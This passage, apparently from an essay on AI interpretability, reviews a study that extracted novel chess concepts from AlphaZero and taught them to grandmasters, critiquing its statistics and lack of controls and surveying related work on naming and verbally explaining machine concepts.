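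For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less on the prototypes than the students trained on them, as expected, but they also improved less on other random positions. The students trained on the prototypes may therefore have learned good chess in general as well as one specific idea.

The novelty filter tested whether a direction could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the main pattern in human games is (1, 0) and the main pattern in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The closest reconstruction from the human pattern is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64, and the closest from AlphaZero's pattern is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. Schut and colleagues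 kept a direction only if its score was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining directions. Out of 10,000 directions, about 175 would pass both filters.

There is some independent reason to expect new patterns. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. On the raw board the numbers were almost equal, at 728 and 730. But grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to play, so a pattern missing from their games isn't necessarily new to them.

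### Four grandmasters before and after studying the examples

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or explanations of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues had assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

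| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6% for the fourth player, but the scores give 9 points.)

In a puzzle for one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first and went back to e3 only after Black had chased it away by advancing a pawn to h6. That pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes up for the extra bishop move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. White would be losing after the same trade if the pawn were not on h6. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn near White's own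 king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the examples and two of four afterwards.

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply that it was at least 0.3, so the evidence that the gain wasn't luck is weaker than the paper suggests.

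Even if the gain wasn't luck, its cause is uncertain. The paper describes no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. The players may have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong in this test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely for top players, who look for surprising moves all the time. Each concept also went to only one player, so nobody can tell whether a second grandmaster would have learned it. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

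The grandmasters may also have missed some moves because they didn't calculate far enough, not because they lacked a concept. The queen sacrifice is a plausible example, because provoking a weakness is a familiar idea and the hard part is seeing that it works in this position. Schut and colleagues agree that the elements were known but consider the combination new.

### Naming a concept, recognising it and playing better

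The grandmasters' scores measure whether they played better. If playing better counts as understanding, the study is modest evidence that people can come to understand a structure they had no concept for. But the student network also played better after training on the prototypes, and this didn't make either network easier for people to understand. Go players have also improved since superhuman programs appeared, according to research cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). They could have improved by studying the programs' moves, without knowing anything about what happened inside the programs.

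Recognising a concept is closer to what decomposability requires, since a person who can't tell when a part is active can hardly say what it means. Schut and colleagues didn't test whether players could recognise the concepts. A future study could mix puzzles from several concepts and ask players to sort them by concept. Players who succeeded would have learned the category, even if they couldn't describe it.

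A good test would also include unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. It examines a different network, rated 2750 in standard chess, that plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. If AlphaZero's directions also stopped working there, they would represent habits tied to familiar positions more than general ideas about chess.

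Nobody has given the new concepts satisfactory names. Schut and colleagues describe the one with the bishop detour as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but that description would fit many games. The exact definition is the list of weights, which a player can't use, though a computer can check it. The unfamiliar quantity in the rent example, floor area minus 8⅓ m² per room, is different because anyone could calculate and describe it, even though they had never needed it.

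Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such cases. Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies. According to the paper, a useful new word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise. A label alone would not help much, since players could learn to say "bishop detour" and still fail to notice the next one.

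In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) therefore judge a verbal explanation by how well its idea carries over to new positions. Leading language models did poorly on this test, often pointing out superficial facts about the board. Press and Golubev then had the models look for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative, much as Schut and colleagues compared chosen and rejected lines. This nearly tripled the average score. The method produces verbal descriptions, which AlphaZero's directions do not have. However, a description that fits many positions may still not be the reason the engine chose the move.
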